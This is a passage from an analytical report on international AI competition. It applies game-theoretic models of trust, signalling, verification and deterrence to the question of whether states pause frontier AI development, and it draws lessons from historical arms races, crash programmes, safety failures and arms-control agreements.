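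The two kinds of model also predict different effects from a serious but survivable AI accident. In the trust dilemma, an accident that made governments more afraid of losing control would make racing alone less attractive and so lower the threshold for restraint. In the preemption model, it would have no effect or make matters worse. A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. With D at 100, a state that rates its own system 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe places an additional value of 10 on going first. A promise of restraint would ease this mistrust of a rival's competence only if the promise covered deployment.

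In this model, verification lets a state take its time as long as inspectors can confirm that its rival is far from deployment. But if they report that the rival is close, the state that is behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system before it loses. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize.

### When the leader and the laggard have different thresholds

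Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be before each state would pause. They value a safe win at 1, a catastrophe at −C and, if the winner takes all, a safe loss at 0. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's capability but creates a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. Pausing creates no such risk. The parameter σ (sigma) represents the role of luck.

Each state has two thresholds for C: one above which it pauses if the other does, and a second above which it pauses even if the other races. For the leader, the first is

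C = (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the leader's chance of losing) − 1,

where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The chance of losing is the leader's chance when both make the same choice. The laggard's formula is the same with its own, larger chance of losing. Putting W = 1 and σ = 0.1 into all the formulas gives these outcomes:

| Leader's edge | Both race | Depends on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
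|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | – | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | – | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | – | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Mistrust matters most when the two states are level. If they think a catastrophe would be five times as bad as winning would be good, level states pause only if they trust each other. With an edge of 0.1, the leader would pause even if the laggard raced, and once the leader pauses, the laggard prefers to pause too. At 0.2, the leader's edge is larger than the boost from racing, so it can pause on its own over a wide range, and whether both states pause depends on whether the laggard fears a catastrophe enough to stop. More luck also favors pausing, since doubling σ lowers the two thresholds for level states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

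These figures overstate the case for pausing, because the model assumes that a pause removes all risk. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: the states choose only once, each acts as a single decision-maker, and the loser doesn't go on to build its own system. C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than losing to the rival, not how bad extinction is in itself. A government that sees the two outcomes as equally bad therefore has a C of zero and races in every row of the table.

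### Signals that cost something

If mistrust is the obstacle, a peaceful state needs to do more than say it is peaceful, since an aggressive state would say the same. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy state is more willing to risk than an untrustworthy one, such as cutting its forces or giving up an easy chance to expand.

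Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe and test Kydd's model. Two players meet twice, with smaller stakes the first time. Each is either benign or hostile:

| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It alone defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It alone cooperates | −1 | −1 |

With these payoffs, a benign player would need to be 50% sure that the other is benign before cooperating in a single meeting. If there are two meetings and each player is only 20% sure, benign players can still identify each other when the stakes of the first meeting are between 40% and 67% of those of the second. Below 40%, a hostile player also has reason to cooperate, so that it can betray the other when more is at stake. Above 67%, even a benign player won't take the risk. Kydd found that a suitable first step exists however low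 the initial trust is, but the range narrows quickly as trust falls. At 10% trust, the stakes of the first step have to be between 20% and 25% of those of the second, and two governments would be unlikely to judge them that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes had people play the game in a laboratory. As the model predicts, benign players identified each other best at intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less than predicted, stayed unsure even after the most convincing signals, and did worse when they started with little trust. National leaders have advisers and far more information than laboratory subjects, but a mistake would also have far worse consequences for them, so they could easily be even warier.

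A state can easily give a speech about responsible AI development whether or not it means it, so the speech does little to reassure a rival. Stopping a large training run while the rival is only a few months behind would be much more convincing, but only if the rival could verify that the run had stopped.

### Promises that states cannot bind themselves to keep

A state may trust a rival's present intentions and still fear what the rival will do later. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight at all, since war is destructive and some bargain would nearly always leave both sides better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise then. The other side foresees this and may prefer to fight now.

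The same problem makes it hard for states to share the benefits of superintelligence. Even if China knew that an American offer to share them was sincere, it would have no way to enforce the offer once the United States had the system.

Inspection also cannot rule out a later change of leaders or aims, though it can provide a warning. Jervis suggests dividing a large bargain into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. For AI, this favours agreements that keep both sides able to resume development. The approach also depends on AI advancing in steps. If a single advance could be decisive, cheating on the last bargain would be worthwhile even if both sides had kept all the earlier ones.

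### Why inspection is hard to accept

An obvious answer to mistrust is to let the other side look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states so often refuse. In their main model, one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. A deal has to meet two conditions:

- Monitoring must be good enough that cheating would probably come to light, or the monitored state will cheat.
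- Monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to use what it has learned, by attacking or by arming more effectively.

A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If satellites and spies already provide enough information, the monitored state doesn't have to admit inspectors. Otherwise it does, and that creates a new commitment problem, because the inspecting side can't credibly promise to ignore the other secrets it comes across.

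Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. The inspections never reassured Washington, and the United States invaded in 2003. States may also resist inspections to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them because it didn't want other countries to find out that its stocks of war material were dangerously low.

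Better technology doesn't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that tools such as small satellites and AI can improve checks on an agreement but also make espionage more effective. According to Katzke and Futerman's account of *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), arms control works best for technology that has military uses easily told apart from civilian ones and isn't deeply integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces.

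Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but think superintelligence passes. Building it would require enormous, visible data centres, and no economy depends on it yet because it doesn't exist. They suggest keeping the computers that train such systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors see less. This is probably too optimistic. Companies train frontier models to sell them, and the next commercial model may be hard to tell from a step towards superintelligence. An inspector who could tell the difference might also learn the training methods that give a company its lead. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips.

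### Threats of sabotage

Deterrence needs less trust. The best-known argument for it is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They expect that if a state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project through covert cyberattacks on training runs or, in the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

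This could work because sabotage would change the payoffs in the tables. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 4 by racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint. If the likelihood of sabotage cut the 4 to 2, a state would do better by matching a rival's restraint than by racing, and the game would become a trust dilemma. If sabotage also protected a restrained state from the worst result of being left behind, that state would need less trust as well.

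But a would-be saboteur has to know when to act. Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a training run that will produce a decisive system may look much like the one before it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky discuss two standard problems of deterrence that apply here. An adversary can advance by "salami tactics", in steps too small to justify a dangerous response. And when there are several possible attackers, the victim may blame the wrong one. A cyberattack might also delay the project by only a few weeks, after which it would resume with better defences.

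Escalation is the most serious objection. Katzke and Futerman think that a state facing permanent defeat might risk a limited strike, believing it could contain the resulting war. That belief could easily be wrong. The threat of sabotage may also worsen the security dilemma, since a government that fears it will want to hide and harden its data centres, and hidden projects are harder to inspect. Sabotage may therefore be useful as the penalty for breaking an agreement with clear limits. Without such limits, each side would have to guess what the other will tolerate.

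### When survival is at stake

Offensive realists, such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer, doubt that any of this can work between great powers. They argue that survival is a state's primary goal and that no state can be certain of another's intentions, so each must prepare for the worst. In their view, no inspection will be good enough if a single failure could destroy the state.

The trust threshold shows how strong this objection can be. If the payoff for being the only state to show restraint is −100 instead of 0, a state has to be about 99% sure of the other's restraint before it holds back, and no inspectorate is likely to provide that much certainty for long.

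The threshold falls if racing also threatens survival. If racing alone is worth −20, because the state may lose control of its AI, and a mutual race is worth −50, the threshold is about 68%, even though misplaced trust is still worth −100. Worst-case reasoning doesn't settle the choice, because both options have an intolerable worst case. Yoder and Haynes also argue that offensive realism is inconsistent on its own terms, since a rational state can't ignore a costly signal that only a peaceful rival would send. They allow that the theory may still describe how people behave, and their experiment gives some support for this.

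Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed cheating at once and revealed nothing else, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the other side's response. The monitoring state would be no worse off than without a deal, because its rival would have been arming anyway. For AI, this holds only if the state that held back can resume its programme at the point it would have reached without the deal. A state that pauses for a year and then catches its rival cheating has lost a year of progress, along with any staff and chips that went elsewhere. If the rival is by then a few months from a decisive system, even perfect detection comes too late, as realists argue. If a decisive system is still years away, or no single system would be decisive, the betrayed state can recover, and imperfect inspection may be enough.

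## Past technology races: what rivalry did to speed and safety

Many of the formal models predict that fear of a rival makes governments hurry and neglect safety. The evidence on whether this has happened is historical, and most of it concerns weapons.

### Arms races between long-standing rivals

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether arms races lead to war or prevent it. Early statistical studies couldn't settle this because they covered only disputes in which two states had already threatened or used force. They tested whether these disputes were more likely to become wars if the states had been in an arms race, so they missed any arms race that had deterred both sides from having a dispute at all.

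Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided the problem by identifying the arms races first. They studied pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993. A pair counted as racing if, roughly, both states increased their military spending or troop numbers by at least 8% a year for three consecutive years and historical accounts suggested that each was responding to the other. Racing pairs had more disputes and more wars. The study also modelled the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate steps, because hostility might cause both the arming and the fighting, and still found no sign that arms races deter conflict.

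Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011), in *Just Part of the Game?*, studied when arms races happen during a rivalry. They found that arms races occurred mostly between states that had already clashed repeatedly, and were linked to war mainly in a rivalry's later stages. Past conflict therefore seems to make later arming more likely, although states that keep clashing may arm because they have more to fight over.

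Rider has also proposed an explanation of arms races based mainly on uncertainty. These races are expensive, so both states should prefer to settle their disagreement before one starts. Rider's *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) treats the race as a costly way for uncertain states to reveal information to each other. His tests support the idea that races are most likely when the stakes are important.

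These studies measure military personnel and spending, but not how fast a technology advanced or how carefully anyone tested it. They also define a race as a buildup by both sides, which excludes cases where a state races against a rival that isn't racing. That possibility matters a great deal for AI, and the evidence on it comes from the histories of particular programmes.

Such histories can show how fear of a rival led to a decision and, once both sides' archives open, whether the fear was justified, but they can't show how often this happens. People remember the races that ended in a bomb, a moon landing or a fatal fire. Official inquiries follow disasters, not rushed programmes that turned out fine or rivalries that never became races. We therefore can't use a handful of famous accidents to estimate how likely haste is to cause one.

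### The race against a German bomb

Fear of Nazi Germany started the American atomic bomb project. In 1939 the fear was reasonable, since German chemists had recently discovered nuclear fission and Germany still had excellent physicists such as Werner Heisenberg. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that the fear peaked among American scientists in mid-1942, just as the project moved from research to production. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bombs were due.

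Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed, roughly correctly, that German scientists were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues, and wrongly concluded that they would have made the same decision. This conclusion also suited him because it supported speeding up his own project.

That same month, Germany decided against a crash programme. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe the reasons in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2022). The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. While the Americans overestimated the German programme, the Germans thought it very unlikely that the Americans would succeed.

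Evidence that there was no German bomb accumulated slowly, and the Americans were reluctant to rely on it. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, and it could follow Heisenberg far too easily for him to be running a secret weapons project. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't treat this conclusion as final while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. His caution was reasonable, because spies could have missed a bomb project. But almost nothing short of Germany's defeat would have met his standard, and Wellerstein notes that the uncertainty was convenient for him.

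Other officials changed their minds sooner. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told a few members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he told some of them that it had been in one. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit led the scientific side of Alsos, a mission that followed Allied troops into Europe to look for the German project. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his account, which describes papers found at Strasbourg that November as "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons.

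The American atomic bomb project didn't slow down when Germany turned out to have no serious bomb programme. Its target was now Japan, which had no serious programme either, and some of its leaders were already thinking about the Soviet Union. *Rotblat Account*, by the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had joined only to deter Hitler, and he was the only scientist to leave for that reason when he quit Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, at the end of the year.

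Rotblat's colleagues gave him various reasons for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Fear of a rival had started the project, but none of his colleagues' reasons for finishing it depended on a race.

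That fear almost certainly led the United States to build the bomb sooner. The project took 0.4% of American GDP in 1944, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. The Soviet Union then built its own bomb quickly by stealing American secrets. Any estimate of how many years earlier the two bombs arrived as a result is guesswork.

### A test date set by diplomacy

The Manhattan Project did a good deal of safety work. Its theorists considered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it couldn't. Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, the team blew up about 100 tons of TNT threaded with radioactive material to see how fallout would spread. During Trinity itself, 144 soldiers stood by to evacuate civilians.

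The schedule left less room for caution. Groves ordered the test for 16 July 1945, although forecasters expected better weather on the 18th and 19th, because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether he had a working bomb. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021), by a historian at Los Alamos, describes what followed. A storm arrived during the night, and rain would have brought concentrated fallout down on the surrounding area if the team had fired on time, at 4:00 a.m. Postponing the test to another day would have sent Truman into the talks without an answer. The leaders instead waited an hour and a half, accepting that more local people would be awake to see a secret explosion.

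The Manhattan Project gave up only a little secrecy for safety at the Trinity test. According to the National Security Archive, two of the project's scientists had forecast a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force an evacuation. Nobody warned residents beforehand, evacuated them or told them about the health risks afterwards. A report by researchers working for the Centers for Disease Control, quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, found exposure rates in public areas 10,000 times above present limits.

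Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test, and no other country was close to a bomb. The United States set the deadline for the test because it wanted to bargain from strength with the Soviet Union, which was still an ally. That deadline doesn't explain every safety lapse. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, two physicists who helped assemble the Trinity device, died after plutonium accidents that happened after Japan had announced its surrender.

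### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and that October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American experts concluded that the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground. In a *National Intelligence Estimate* that the U.S. State Department has since published, analysts estimated that the fastest build-up they considered plausible would give the Soviets this ability by about mid-1961.

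The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts that different agencies had made the year before for the number of Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Forecast made in 1960 by | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs built in response, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. This doesn't prove dishonesty, because people can easily settle on the figure that suits them when evidence is thin.

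Better evidence, much of it from the first spy satellites, soon brought the estimates down. In early September 1961, according to a memo in the U.S. State Department's published records, officials thought their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". Later that month, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut it to between 10 and 25. Even that may have been too high, since State Department records include a later estimate that the Soviets had deployed their first type of ICBM on only four launchers. The United States had about forty ICBMs in 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, remembered the 1961 estimate as four, and Belfield and Ruhl repeat this, but the published September document does not give that figure.

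American analysts had assumed a steady Soviet build-up. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In its draft *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA accepted that its estimates had contributed to the scare but denied that they had caused it. It mostly blamed the impression Soviet successes had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an interest in reaching this conclusion, though Sputnik did alarm many people who had never seen an intelligence estimate.

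The ICBM scare continued to have effects after the numbers behind it were corrected. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the scare set patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted through the Cold War and beyond. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles well after its leaders knew they were ahead. By then the programme had budgets, contractors and supporters in Congress.

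By mid-1964, American analysts put the number of operational Soviet launchers at 205 to 235, close to what the Army and Navy had expected a year earlier, so the missile gap forecast arguably came true late. But the United States had been building missiles rapidly in the meantime, and nobody knows how many the Soviet Union would have built if it hadn't.

### Scientists who wrongly believed they were racing

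Belfield and Ruhl draw a general warning from the atomic bomb and the missile gap. Twice in twenty years, some of the most talented people of their generation believed they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian enemy. They pushed for a crash programme and helped to carry it out, but the enemy had no such programme. The main effect of their work was to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Einstein, the physicist Leo Szilard and Ellsberg all later regretted their part.

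A similar case occurred in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers and the United States expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviets had about 30 of the new M-4 bombers in 1956 and built fewer than 100 in total.

Belfield and Ruhl accept that some crash programmes are justified, and that American scientists were right to press for the bomb given what they knew in 1942. But they criticise governments for putting too little effort into finding out whether they were in a race, and for sidelining people who doubted it. They expect such errors to be especially likely with AI, since software is harder to verify than traditional weapons. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a country could easily fake an advance in AI and send its rivals chasing something that nobody can build.

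Governments have also underestimated their rivals. Some American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years. A government that dismissed every warning about a rival would sometimes be wrong. Two or three races chosen because a government overestimated its rival can't show whether that error is more common than underestimating one.

The analogy with AI is also imperfect, because Germany had no serious bomb project, whereas Chinese companies plainly do build frontier models. A similar mistake today would probably be about how fast China is moving and what it is aiming for. If Rendall and colleagues are right to doubt that China is set on racing to superintelligence, the example of Groves is discouraging, because he had fairly good evidence about his rival for more than a year before the test and didn't slow down.

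### Weapons kept ready to fire

Rivalry can make a technology more dangerous without speeding up its development. During the Cold War, the United States kept many of its nuclear weapons ready to use at short notice because it feared a surprise attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan (1993) studied the consequences in *The Limits of Safety*.

Sagan used the record to test two theories of accidents. One is that an organisation can run a hazardous operation almost perfectly if it has good training, backup systems and leaders who care about safety. The other is that complicated and tightly connected systems will sooner or later have accidents whatever people do, and that backups can create new ways to fail. Sagan found many near misses involving American nuclear weapons in the archives and concluded that they fitted the second theory better, even though the absence of any accidental explosion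 had made these weapons look like an easy case for the first.

Several nuclear close calls happened during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, fired at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. This set off alarms at other bases, and at one in Wisconsin a wiring error sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. In Montana, crews rushing the first Minuteman missiles into service bypassed safeguards that should have kept the crews from launching them on their own. At Vandenberg in California, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch even though it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the same base. Apparently nobody in charge had considered how Soviet leaders might interpret this.

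The Air Force also kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where a surprise attack couldn't destroy them. One crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium. After Thule, the United States ended the routine flights, and its deterrent remained effective without them.

Sagan's evidence doesn't show whether safeguards or luck prevented something worse, and it is mostly American because Soviet records were closed. Still, it shows how rivalry can get in the way of safety even when everybody takes safety seriously. A weapon has to work whenever its owner wants it to and never at any other time, and fear of an enemy makes commanders worry more about the first requirement. The Air Force also had little incentive to publicise its near misses, which made them harder to learn from.

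### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

The United States and the Soviet Union did race to the moon. President Kennedy promised in 1961 to land a man there by the end of the decade, and in 1964 the Soviet leadership secretly committed to a landing of its own. Each side lost a crew in the first four months of 1967.

On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal for Apollo 1. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and plenty of flammable nylon and Velcro. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure held it shut. NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket had no fuel in it. Its review board never established exactly what started the fire, but found serious faults in design, workmanship and quality control.

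The case for blaming the Apollo 1 fire on schedule pressure is good but circumstantial. The manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with more than a hundred planned engineering changes unfinished. Soon after the fire, Gene Kranz, one of NASA's flight directors, told his staff that they had all been too keen to keep to the schedule. Overconfidence is another explanation, since NASA had used pure oxygen on every earlier crewed flight without a fire. Schedule pressure may well have reinforced that overconfidence, because a manager under pressure is less likely to question something that has always worked.

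Soviet engineers were under even more obvious pressure. By April 1967 the Soviet Union hadn't sent up a cosmonaut for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crews in their Gemini programme. Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme, *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), reports that all three uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft went badly. One ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and in another the heat shield burned through. The next flight carried Vladimir Komarov, who died on 24 April when his parachute failed. Mission controllers had planned to launch three more cosmonauts the day after Komarov's launch, in a spacecraft that probably had the same parachute defect. They cancelled only because Komarov's craft was already in trouble.

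Rivalry also kept the two sides from learning from each other. In 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, died in a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed his death until 1986. The news probably would not have saved the Apollo 1 crew, because American laboratories had already had oxygen fires of their own, but it might have made the danger harder to ignore.

After the accidents, NASA flew no crews for almost 21 months and the Soviet Union flew none for 18. NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced much of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen on the launch pad. It still landed astronauts on the moon in July 1969, five months before its end-of-decade deadline. The United States won the race despite a long pause for safety, although the Soviet pause helped.

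NASA was soon hurrying again. In December 1968 it sent Apollo 8 around the moon on only the second crewed flight of the redesigned spacecraft, partly because the CIA had warned that the Soviets might get there first. The mission succeeded, and few people now cite it as reckless. If the engine had failed in lunar orbit, there would have been an inquiry, which would probably have examined schedule pressure.

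### A commercial race: Boeing and Airbus

Companies can produce similar failures without a foreign enemy. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020.

The trouble with Boeing's 737 MAX has been traced to December 2010, when Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Orders poured in, and the following summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus planes. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

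The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it down again, and let the software act on data from a single sensor. Boeing badly wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if regulators required such training, which gave it a reason to play down how much MCAS mattered. The company assumed that a pilot would respond to an MCAS fault within four seconds. It didn't tell the regulator that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

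The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure in this work. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

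Competition can't be the whole explanation. Airbus was in the same contest, and its re-engined plane had no comparable flaw. But Boeing had fallen behind, and in the formal models too, the laggard often skimps on safety. Boeing's managers would have been tempted to cut costs even without a competitor. The Democratic staff who wrote the report also had a political interest in faulting a company and an agency that many Republicans defended.

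Regulators eventually grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, even though the regulatory system had been weakened. China grounded it the day after the second crash, most other countries followed, and the FAA gave way two days after China. The plane stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months, while Airbus kept selling its own. No outside authority could have stopped Groves, the US Air Force or the Soviet space programme in this way, because only their own governments had that power, and those governments had set the deadlines.

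## Past agreements between distrustful states

Rival governments sometimes agree to mutual limits. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. In some, such as the Treaty of Versailles, a winner imposed terms on a loser. The most useful agreements for thinking about AI are those that rivals signed freely while suspecting that the other side might cheat. Their success depended heavily on how each side could check the other's compliance.

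### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee produced that March with the help of Robert Oppenheimer and other experts. They thought inspectors could never stop a state from cheating if it ran its own dangerous facilities. They therefore proposed that a new UN body own the world's uranium mines and any plants that could serve a weapons programme. The body would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed.

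President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June, Baruch told a UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had revised the plan to remove the Security Council veto in atomic matters and to threaten violators with swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to let outsiders survey its resources at the start, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

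Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this order of events a hidden American veto, because Washington could have pulled out halfway, after learning a great deal and giving up very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

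The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. At the time, only the United States had any. The Soviet Union would keep its veto, and each country would punish its own violators. When the commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to defeat the plan.

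A fairer sequence probably wouldn't have saved the plan, whose failure Zaidi and Dafoe call "overdetermined". Stalin had been fully committed to building his own bomb since August 1945 and didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected their monopoly to last for years. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

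Both sides also had weaknesses to hide. Soviet leaders feared that inspections would help the United States find targets for a preventive strike, which several American generals and newspaper columnists favoured. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs even at the end of 1947, and openness might have revealed how small its arsenal was.

Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have needed radically different circumstances, such as rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much more about American than Soviet thinking.

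### Limits that each side could check from a distance

Later negotiators had more success when they began with what each side could already see. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had taken the same approach. Battleships take years to build and are very hard to hide, so the naval powers could limit them without admitting inspectors.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union abruptly resumed in September 1961 with a series that included the largest man-made explosion in history. Talks on a permanent ban stalled over underground tests, which seismologists couldn't always tell apart from earthquakes. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets would accept no more than three.

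In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned only the tests they could detect from abroad, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more nuclear tests after signing the treaty than before.

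In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on strategic weapons without reaching an agreement. In 1972 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a freeze on missile launchers and a treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough to count silos and submarines. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and neither had to admit inspectors.

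In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar was a violation. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew so that it could build more missile defences.

However, SALT limited launchers, which were easier to count than warheads but mattered less, and both sides went on to put several warheads on each missile. They could have banned flight tests of such missiles and monitored the ban fairly well with radar and other sensors. But the United States was ahead in this technology, and neither government proposed terms the other was likely to accept. The Americans deployed their first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, and the Soviets followed about five years later. Since Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, American planners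 soon worried that a surprise attack could destroy their silos. The United States had kept its lead for a few years and arguably ended up less safe. This may be the closest Cold War parallel to a country that won't slow down its AI developers because it is ahead.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies with lessons for AI, separates agreements that set up monitoring institutions from those that rely on voluntary compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which relies on voluntary compliance, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors.

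The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made vaccines and other medical products. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

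Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had been certain that the Americans had a secret programme too. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured the American sites and found them abandoned or converted. His account may be self-serving, but if it is true, the lack of inspections not only let the Soviet Union cheat but also let the people who were cheating believe they were only keeping up with the Americans.

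Governments spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Both objections had some force, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

### The INF Treaty

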